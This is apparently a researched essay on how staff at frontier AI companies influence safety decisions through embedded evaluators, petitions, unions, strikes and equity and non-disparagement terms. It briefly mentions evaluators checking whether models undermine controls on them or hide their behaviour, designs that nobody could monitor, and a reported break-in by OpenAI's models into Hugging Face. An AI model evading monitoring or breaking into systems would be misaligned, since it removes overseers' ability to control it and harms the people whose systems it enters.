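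Apollo has six researchers at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI chooses them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, with six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can also meet only researchers whom OpenAI has approved. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a narrower scope than it proposed in October. Goodfire is examining the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

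OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish anything based on what employees tell its assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

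Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored signs of a model hiding its behaviour. Apollo can't simply publish what she said, but it can look for the same signs in the training records and publish what it finds, if those records fall within the agreed scope. However, she can talk to Apollo only if OpenAI has put her on the list of staff allowed to do so, and a short list makes it easy to guess who gave the tip.

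Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but has not kept Altman's promise. That seems right. OpenAI's arrangement gives outsiders a useful look at particular questions. Anthropic's arrangement is better for an employee with an unexpected worry about something other than architecture, because the employee can walk over to METR's desks and talk to its staff.

### Secrecy and fear

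OpenAI and Anthropic have secrets worth protecting. A competitor or foreign government that learns of a better model design can copy the idea without stealing any weights. Leaks about architecture could also make AI less safe. Pachocki warned in September of a race to build models that nobody can monitor, and a rumour that OpenAI had gained an advantage from a design like that could help start such a race.

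Outside reviewers add to the risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is a small number for two decades and covers many kinds of suppliers, but a single leak from a frontier AI company could be very expensive. They recommend ordinary precautions, such as vetting reviewers, limiting what each one can open and logging the files they read. A company whose official channel had these controls would have a much stronger case for banning private Signal chats.

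A company could still give the people it dismisses a written reason. OpenAI may be right not to publish its evidence, which could reveal the secret it was trying to protect or expose other employees. But a private letter saying which policy each person had broken, and roughly when, would have revealed little to people who already knew the secrets, and it would have given the Safety and Security Committee something to check.

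Without reasons, the remaining staff have to guess. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But his claim is plausible, because an employee who sees METR's official contact lose his job over how he talked to METR may decide to say as little as possible to any assessor, approved or not.

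That silence could also hurt the company, which needs employees to report things that look slightly wrong before anyone knows whether they matter, as the suspicious activity before the Hugging Face break-in did. The dismissals may have made OpenAI's secrets safer, but they also drew unwelcome attention from lawmakers, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI also lost three people who knew a great deal about monitoring its models.

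The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The company could easily do this by naming the approved messaging apps, listing the forbidden subjects and saying who can authorise exceptions. Such rules would give employees who followed them a good defence and make it easier for OpenAI to justify dismissing those who didn't.

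## Petitions, strikes and unions

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 and carried on with its work. It could hardly have done the same in 2023, when about 700 employees threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft. Most collective action at AI companies involves more than three people but a smaller share of the staff than the 2023 threat did. How much it achieves depends on how many people join, who they are and how much the company would lose by giving in.

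### Thirty resignations at once

Suppose an AI company is about to sign a military contract worth $300 million in profit, and one researcher threatens to quit over it. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Replacing her would cost $10 million in recruitment, signing bonuses and lost work, so the company lets her quit and signs the contract.

Now suppose thirty researchers object. If they leave one by one over several years, the company spends $300 million replacing them (30 × $10 million), which is what the contract is worth. If they all leave in the same week, the next model also comes out three months late, because too few people remain who know how to train it. Say the delay costs another $600 million.

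| Who leaves | Cost of replacing them | Cost of delay | Total cost of refusing | Cost of conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | $10 million | None | $10 million | $300 million |
| Thirty, over several years | $300 million | None | $300 million | $300 million |
| Thirty, in one week | $300 million | $600 million | $900 million | $300 million |

The managers still have to decide whether the thirty would really leave. Conceding makes sense if the chance of a mass walkout is more than one in three (300 ÷ 900). The single researcher's threat fails even if everyone knows she will carry it out.

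A clever manager would try to split the group. If ten of the thirty could keep the model on schedule, the company might pay each of them $8 million to stay. That would cost $80 million, and losing the other twenty would cost $200 million, so refusing would be $20 million cheaper than giving in. The organisers' hardest job is to stop those ten from taking the money.

A company can also break up a group by insisting on dealing with its members individually. In April 2026, more than 600 people laid off by the software company Oracle wrote to ask for better severance, and Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. They sent those too, but nothing happened, according to Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*. They had little leverage anyway, because they no longer had any work to withhold.

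### Google staff against Maven and Nimbus

The best-known success concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In 2018, Google employees who wanted the company to leave the project circulated an open letter, asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss how to protest, according to IPS Journal. Thousands signed a petition, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Google said it would not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

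The staff changed what Google did for about seven years, until the company dropped the promise in February 2025. But the Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and the American military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

The next big protest was on 16 April 2024, when employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. They opposed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 28 people that week and more in the following days. The protest group No Tech for Apartheid puts the total at about 50, a number Google had not confirmed, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

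Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption inside its buildings. Some of the dismissed workers replied that many of them had never entered the offices. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law. Google kept the contract, and nobody has reported an outcome for the complaint.

A few dozen staff are easier to replace than thousands, but the contracts also differed. Maven was up for renewal, so Google could leave without breaching the contract. Google had signed Nimbus three years before the sit-ins, and one of its lawyers had warned before the bid that the terms would be non-negotiable and would favour the government. Leaving would have meant a dispute with a customer in a stronger contractual position. Staff who object to a deal therefore have a much better chance of stopping it before the company signs.

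Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' collective action at Columbia University, told Bansal that rolling layoffs since late 2022 had also left these workers feeling much less secure in their jobs than they did five or ten years ago. AI researchers are the obvious exception, but they are a minority of Google's staff.

### The military-use letters and the London union

In March 2026, after the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its restrictions on military use, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent*. Groups representing workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already protested in a statement published by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026). In April Google agreed to let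 the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 600 Google employees opposed the deal in another open letter, but Google went ahead with it.

Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* says that the Pentagon's agreements rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but give the companies no right to veto what the government does. Some of the protesters' concerns therefore appear in the text, though there is no evidence that their letters were the reason. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading AI lab to refuse such a deal, and its chief executive did not need a petition to persuade him.

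Staff at Google DeepMind's London office turned to a union instead. They wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries, restore its promise about weapons, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. In April, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition.

The percentage shows how the union's members felt but not how many there were. Google said there had been "no vote to unionise", according to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*. This was correct, although many headlines suggested otherwise. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that on 20 May Google declined to recognise the union and its partner, Unite, but agreed to talks through a public mediation body.

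The talks did not produce an agreement. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union accused managers of leaving the matter to human resources as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, says that on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles such disputes, to order a ballot. It says about 1,000 staff would be eligible. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number at 1,200 and said on 1 December that the vote was coming soon.

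Winning the ballot would not give the union a say over military contracts. DeepMind's lawyers argue that the union could bargain only about matters like holiday pay and hours, and Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also describes British law as limiting unions to subjects such as working conditions. The demand for a right to refuse certain projects has the best chance of fitting within those limits, and a much better one than a demand that Google stop selling to an army, because it concerns what an employer can make a person do at work.

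Union recognition might still help people who are afraid to speak by giving them a permanent organisation with officials Google does not employ. Recruiting in Google's UK offices is also becoming easier. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, sign up staff there.

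The staff's strongest threat is to withhold their work. They have discussed "research strikes", in which they would turn up but avoid any work likely to improve Gemini much. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's human resources team worries a lot about people leaving and that the company has had no layoffs in years. But there has been no strike. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who helped organise the campaign and resigned in October, decided that petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said in an interview quoted by HR NEWS.

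### A letter the chief executive signed too

The largest joint statement by AI staff appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of several competing companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day and reprinted a breakdown by Andrew Trask:

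| Company | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Senior people signed at a higher rate than these figures suggest. According to Fortune (2026), they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Google did not endorse it and said only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely", according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

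This is impressive evidence of agreement, but the letter asked no company to decide anything, so it is poor evidence of leverage. Anthropic repeated its own policy by endorsing the letter, since it had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI work. OpenAI committed itself to very little by agreeing that the world might need to pace AI development at some point.

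Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, would probably see more staff influence in these endorsements. He argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear that their employees will decide they are "the bad guys" and leave. OpenAI may have endorsed the letter to reassure the 350 people who had signed it, or equally because its leaders agreed with it. No public evidence shows which explanation is right. A demand that managers had already turned down would be a better test of staff influence.

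A chief executive's signature also makes it safe for everyone else to sign, so the total is weak evidence of how many would back a letter their boss opposed. But the letter did give would-be organisers the names of a great many people at competing companies who were willing to sign the same thing, which they had not had before.

### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly warned that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Two days later Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The coalition aims to win stronger safeguards and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to a New York Times report carried in The Irish Times. Mishkin asked people staying in their jobs to think about "how to use your leverage in staying".

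By then staff at several companies were discussing AI risk in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some were urging their executives to pause development. A few joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Forming a lasting group was a sensible thing to try next.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the Coalition helps interested employees and is looking at other ways to organise. Neither he nor The New York Times mentions any strike, any demand it has made of a company, or how many members it has. It may well do useful work in private, since naming members would expose them to their employers, but there is no sign yet that it has changed a company's decision.

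### What American law protects

Concerted activity is action by two or more employees over their working conditions. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 bars most private employers in the United States from punishing employees for it, whether or not they have a union. In NLRB v. Washington Aluminum (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. They had no union and had made no formal demand before they left.

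The Act does not cover supervisors. Congress excluded them in 1947 because it thought employers were entitled to the loyalty of the people who run the workplace for them. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgment on the employer's behalf to do things like hire, dismiss, discipline, promote or assign work to others. The test is what people do rather than their job title, so a "team lead" who only gives technical advice may be covered, while a researcher who decides what ten colleagues work on probably isn't. The courts also exclude managers who make company policy. As a result, the AI staff whom a company would find hardest to lose are often unprotected.

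Working conditions include pay, hours, discipline, physical safety, staffing and surveillance. More than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition this year against a programme that records their computer use to train AI. Bansal reports that Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. This was a small concession, but more than most of the military petitions achieved.

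Labor law protects strikes over public safety less clearly. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that the law protects employees who act together on political questions that affect them as employees, such as the minimum wage, but said that at some point the connection to their jobs becomes too weak. Engineers who strike because a model might help someone build a biological weapon are trying to protect everyone, so their employer can argue that they are acting as citizens rather than as employees. Even the fear that AI could kill them at work might not count as a concern about working conditions. Alexander says that a general disaster legally affects working conditions only if it would harm those conditions more than it harms everything else.

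A company can dismiss people for taking part in an unprotected strike, though the strike isn't a crime. Protection depends on the strike's method as well as its cause. American law generally doesn't protect workers who occupy an employer's premises, as in the Nimbus sit-ins. It also generally doesn't protect workers who stay on the payroll while refusing part of their job, as researchers striking in California probably would.

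Legal protection for workers has limits. During a strike over pay or conditions, a company can legally hire permanent replacements, and the strikers then have to wait for vacancies. Someone dismissed illegally can win reinstatement and lost pay, but the case may take years. A researcher on a work visa has the same rights but, if dismissed, may have to leave the country long before the case ends.

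### Alexander's case for organising

Alexander argued in November 2026 that AI staff should organise, and could skip most of the legal procedures. A union can gain recognition by winning a secret ballot, or the employer can grant it voluntarily. The company must then bargain with it in good faith, but has no duty to agree. Alexander expects AI staff to prefer a looser arrangement. Two employees with a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be engaged in concerted activity, and they could call their group a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

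He points out that many safety demands are also workplace demands, including whistleblower protection, audits and the size of safety teams. Automated AI research is the best example because it threatens the researchers' own jobs, so demands about it might attract colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe. For demands that aren't about the workplace, he relies on good researchers being scarce. He says they are worth tens of millions of dollars each, so a company would be reluctant to dismiss dozens of them even if the law allowed it.

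A staff organisation could help managers too. Executives find it hard to make believable promises about safety, because nobody inside the company can hold them to those promises. If a staff group would protest when its company broke a promise, outsiders would have more reason to trust that promise. This seems to be the most original part of the argument, and it applies even where staff admire their leaders. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a promise Amodei and Altman made in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The group could start by asking for a date and a list of what the evaluators may see.

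Alexander also thinks a union might have made OpenAI more careful before it dismissed the three safety researchers in October. He considers the accusations against them probably false, though OpenAI has stood by the accusations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A traditional union contract might have helped settle the matter, since many require a good reason for dismissal and let an independent arbitrator examine it. The informal group that Alexander recommends would have no contract, and so no arbitrator, and could only have threatened to cause trouble.

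### Deals between staff of rival companies

Part of Alexander's proposal deals with competition between companies. In one hypothetical case, OpenAI's leaders want to build a looped transformer, a model that passes its work repeatedly through the same layers and can reason for longer without writing anything down. Researchers object that nobody could monitor it. Altman replies that Anthropic will build one if OpenAI doesn't. The OpenAI group then asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether its members would strike over the same design. If they say yes, neither company has to fear that the other will build one.

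The companies would have trouble agreeing among themselves to hold back their products, because antitrust law restricts such agreements between competitors. Two people told The New York Times that both OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about this in September. Workers have more freedom because antitrust law has an exemption for labour. Without it, every strike by a union with members at several firms could look like an illegal cartel.

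Unions can lose their exemption from antitrust law by teaming up with employers. In Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3 (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere. In United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965), it held that a union could lose the exemption by agreeing with one set of employers to impose terms on others.

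These cases count against using the plan in the way executives would like most. Alexander suggests that staff could make deals when their bosses' "hands are tied", but the more the bosses encourage this, the more the deals look like an agreement between the companies with the staff as go-betweens. Each group would be safer if it reached its own decision, kept executives out of the discussions and tied its demand to working conditions, though the last is difficult when the demand concerns a model's design.

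Alexander admits that his example may be borderline legal. He would go ahead anyway, because he expects good publicity, weak penalties and courts that move more slowly than AI progress. That is a lot to ask of an employee based on a blogger's forecast, particularly because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

The plan also would not stop Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek from building the looped transformer, as Alexander acknowledges, and no court could close that gap. He hopes a deal between two staff groups would give the rest of the industry, or a government, something to copy.

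### Who would strike, and for what

Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because models like Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance. This is truer of some staff than of others. If researchers strike, customers can keep using and paying for the existing model, and the company suffers only when its next model is late. A strike by the engineers who keep the service running could do damage within days, but the company could probably replace them more easily. A strike by both groups would be far stronger than a strike by either. Alexander advises acting soon because he fears AI could start making researchers obsolete as early as next year.

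Staff also disagree about what they would strike for. Liguori says most people at DeepMind share Anthropic's objections to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but disagree about other military work, and that many think the West needs AI to defend itself against Russia and China. One of the London organisers told Steinhorn that Americans seemed more worried about human extinction than about defence contracts. Given these differences, British and American staff would have to choose their first joint demand carefully.

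Many employees may not want more caution. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, one commenter who had talked to staff at the major labs thought that workers there were on the whole less concerned about safety than their managers, but admitted to having little data. Mint's more recent *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* describes a different split, with some researchers calling for a pause while managers worry about their competitive position. Both accounts could be right, because the researchers who talk to reporters may not be typical of a company with thousands of engineers and salespeople.

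In 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter calling for their chief executive's return. In 2026, about 3% had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening it came out, though the company supported it. The comparison is rough because only the first letter concerned everyone's job, and the company was more than ten times as large by 2026, so the drop doesn't prove that those who didn't sign are indifferent to risk. It does suggest that a staff organisation run by majority vote might use its power to push for better pay, job security or even faster releases.

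Alexander answers that a few dozen of the right people are enough. That may be so, but their colleagues would also have to refuse to take over their work.

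## Share vesting and agreements not to speak

A researcher who threatens to quit an AI company may have to give up millions of dollars to carry out the threat. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which are often worth far more than the salary. Staff come to own the promised shares on a schedule, called vesting, provided they stay at the company. Some companies instead grant options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Options vest in the same way.

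A typical vesting schedule lasts four years. Nothing vests during an initial waiting period, traditionally a year, and after that a little more vests every month or quarter. At Anthropic the waiting period is six months, according to Axios' *Scoop*, which reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned two months before it ended. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped the waiting period for new staff.

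### What leaving costs

Suppose an AI company promises a new engineer shares worth $4.8 million over four years, or $100,000 for each month of work. Her first vesting date comes after six months, and the rest vest monthly. (These figures are invented, and they ignore tax and any change in the share price.)

| When she leaves | Shares she keeps | Shares she forfeits | Forfeited shares she had already worked for |
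|---|---|---|---|
| After five months | None | $4.8 million | $500,000 |
| Just after six months | $600,000 | $4.2 million | None |
| After two years | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | None |

An employee who begins to have doubts in her fifth month gains $600,000 by staying a few more weeks, until her first vesting date. If she leaves after that date, she forfeits only pay for work she hasn't done yet, and a competitor might offer her just as much.

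If the share price has tripled by the end of her second year, the half she hasn't earned is worth $7.2 million, more than the whole grant was worth when the company promised it. A new employer would have to be very keen to hire her to match that. The fastest-growing companies therefore have the strongest hold on their staff, even on people who have been there for years.

Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, and staff usually have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Each could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, so someone with $20 million in shares could sell only a tenth of them.

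Private deals are a limited alternative. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't let special-purpose vehicles, which pool investors' money, buy its stock. The company seemed unlikely, however, to do much about vehicles that had already bought some. A private company can thus largely decide when its staff get paid for their shares, and whether former staff get paid at all.

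### OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle very advanced AI responsibly, left the company in April 2024. OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He refused because he wanted to be free to do so later. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says his refusal put about $2 million of vested shares at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth.

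Kokotajlo mentioned his decision on an online forum. Willison (2024) quotes Vox journalist Kelsey Piper's 17 May article about the agreement. The agreement barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested shares.

Sam Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision. The threat had worked even if OpenAI never carried it out, because most departing staff signed.

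On 22 May Piper published a second article in Vox, this time with the documents. One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested shares. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for more time, an OpenAI representative warned that not signing could affect their shares and added that "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested shares was "egregious and unusual".

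One former employee refused to sign the first set of papers and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. If he still refused, he would keep his shares but might be unable to sell them for years, and Altman could still have said truthfully that nobody had lost shares.

The documents also made the executives' apologies harder to believe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel shares or block their sale. The signatures don't prove that either man knew about the provision, because executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them closely. According to Fortune (2025),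 a former OpenAI researcher declared in court papers in April 2025 that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew of the practice.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and told former staff in writing that it would not cancel their vested shares or enforce their promises not to criticise the company, as NBC Los Angeles reported. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the former employee. These probably involved mostly senior people who could negotiate their own terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered most past employees. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would also let former staff sell shares in tender offers on the same terms as current staff.

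It is hard to say how many people this freed. AIWI cites an online post saying that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* suggests that former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI say so publicly, so that readers can draw conclusions about those who don't. The idea comes from internet companies that could not legally reveal secret demands for customers' data. They posted a notice saying they had received no such demand, and took it down if one arrived. A low count of former employees speaking up is weak evidence that the rest were still bound, because most of those who got the letter had no particular reason to announce their release.

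OpenAI had little to lose by dropping the clause, since it didn't have to give up any product or contract. The clause also threatened the savings of everyone at the company, including people who had never worried about AI safety. Piper's sources described a "firestorm" among the staff, and a company that depends on its researchers can't easily let them doubt that their pay is really theirs.

In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting concerns to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 August Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman to ask for copies of any new agreements, a list of SEC investigations into the company,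 and the number of employees who had requested permission to give information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). No outcome of the complaint has become public.

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested shares. He said that Anthropic was removing them, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Much less is known about exit agreements at other AI companies.

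### Three promises that people confuse

OpenAI's exit papers combined several promises with different effects, though people often call any contract that keeps someone quiet an "NDA", short for non-disclosure agreement.

| Promise | What it forbids | When people usually make it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Revealing the company's secrets, such as a model's design | On joining |
| Non-disparagement | Criticising the company, even with public information | On leaving, often in return for money |
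| Non-disclosure of the agreement | Telling anyone that the agreement exists, or what it says | On leaving, in the same papers |

Suppose an engineer knows that a model failed a safety test. A confidentiality agreement stops her from publishing the result, but she can still tell a newspaper that she thinks her former employer is reckless. If she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, she can't say that either, even if she relies only on published news reports. And if she has to keep the agreement secret, she can't explain her silence, so the public may take it for approval. Kokotajlo avoided the last two restrictions, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI still applied.

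American courts generally enforce confidentiality agreements, because companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their secrets. But companies can't use them to stop people from reporting to regulators, or to stop ordinary employees from discussing their pay and working conditions.

The legal limits on non-disparagement agreements depend mostly on what the person wants to talk about. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, protects people who describe conduct at work that they reasonably believe is illegal. The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 is much narrower, covering only sexual harassment and assault, and only agreements made before the dispute began.

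In McLaren Macomb (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a hospital had broken the law simply by offering laid-off workers severance pay in return for broad promises not to criticise it or reveal the agreement's terms. The ruling helps workers against both kinds of promise, but it doesn't protect supervisors, and the Board often reverses its rulings when its majority changes.

These laws leave a large gap, because releasing a dangerous model can be legal. A company can probably still pay a departing research manager to promise never to call such a release reckless and never to disclose the payment. California requires employers to give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about exit agreements, but OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have met that requirement.

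OpenAI's agreement had a different legal weakness. Each side of a contract normally has to give something, and OpenAI gave only shares that departing staff had already earned. The company could have argued that its incorporation papers made those shares conditional from the start, but it backed down before any court had to decide.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its employees held a combined stake worth about $232 billion at the offer price of $83, or an average of roughly $44 million each, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Individual stakes vary widely. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million in equity. The research firm Sacra estimates that there are about 2,800 millionaires, including former staff, but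 it counts only vested equity and assumes a lower valuation.

After a listing, staff and early investors usually face a lock-up, an agreement not to sell their shares for a fixed period, often three to six months. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the founders must generally hold their shares for up to a year, though they can sell as much as 29% after about six months. However, Dario Amodei sold shares worth about $280 million in the listing itself, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

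An employee with $10 million in vested shares could therefore turn about $4.5 million into cash within a few months, if the price holds. Anthropic can't take that money back or exclude her from the next share sale for criticising the company. Vesting still gives people a reason to stay. At the end of September, Anthropic's staff had $119 billion in paper gains on their options, of which $46 billion had not vested.

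Anthropic's listing probably gives early employees the most financial independence. Options granted up to 2023 let them buy shares for 52 cents on average, so they would still be rich if the share price fell by half. Many of them would also be the hardest for Anthropic to replace. Employees who joined shortly before the listing have had much less time for their shares to vest and stand to gain less from each one.

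A public share price also gives staff a new reason to keep quiet. A listed company's valuation can fall within minutes of bad news, while a private company's changes mainly when it raises money. A 1% fall in Anthropic's shares from the offer price costs its employees about $2.3 billion, or $440,000 each on average. If an employee publicly accuses the company of recklessness, her colleagues might blame her for losses like that.

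They might be wrong to blame her, because share prices fall for many reasons. The day after the listing, Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10% before the market opened. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) attributed the drop to fear of heavy selling by staff and other early holders, and to falls in other AI stocks. By 24 November, Anthropic's shares were trading below $83.

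She could sell her shares first and speak afterwards, but it is illegal to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. Most Anthropic staff also have to use trading plans for their remaining shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. These staff set the amount, price and date of their sales in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. A plan she set up in good faith before learning of a safety failure would usually protect her from an accusation of insider trading. Teresa Greenip, who advises Anthropic employees on their wealth, expects the plans to let executives discuss sensitive matters more openly with staff. That would help anyone who wants to object to a decision before it is final.

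The shares have traded for little more than two weeks, so there is no record yet of whether Anthropic's staff have become more or less outspoken. Those who sell enough to live on will probably feel freer to speak, while those still waiting for most of their shares to vest have more reason to be careful. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic worried before the listing that money might matter more to its staff than its mission. Some applicants were paying over $4,000 for private coaching to get a job there.

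Pledges to charity may weaken the share price's influence on founders and staff. Employees have pledged some of their shares, and the founders have pledged 80% of theirs, so the founders would personally bear only a fifth of any loss. But the charities would bear the rest, and a donor who expects the money to save lives may be just as reluctant to hurt the share price as a colleague who wants to buy a house.

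## Resigning, quietly or in public

A threat to resign gives an employee leverage only until they carry it out. After that, the company has lost their work and can't get it back by giving in, though it may still fear what they will say in public, who will follow them, or what they will build next. Staff at frontier AI companies have left quietly, with a public warning, in groups, and to found or join a rival, and each way of leaving affects their influence differently.

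### Four ways to leave

When people resign quietly, managers may hear the reason in a last conversation, but the public doesn't, and whoever takes over the job may never learn that there was a dispute. One quiet exit hardly matters to a company with thousands of employees, but a long series can empty a team. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI's work on the long-term dangers of AI, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, estimated that nearly half of the staff doing this work had gone. He thought they were giving up one by one, without any plan. Hirschman predicted this kind of loss for organisations that are easy to leave.

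An employee who resigns with a public warning deprives the company of their work, as someone who resigns quietly does, but also tells outsiders that someone who knows the company well is alarmed. Journalists, lawmakers and former colleagues then put pressure on the company, so the employee has little control over what they ask for.

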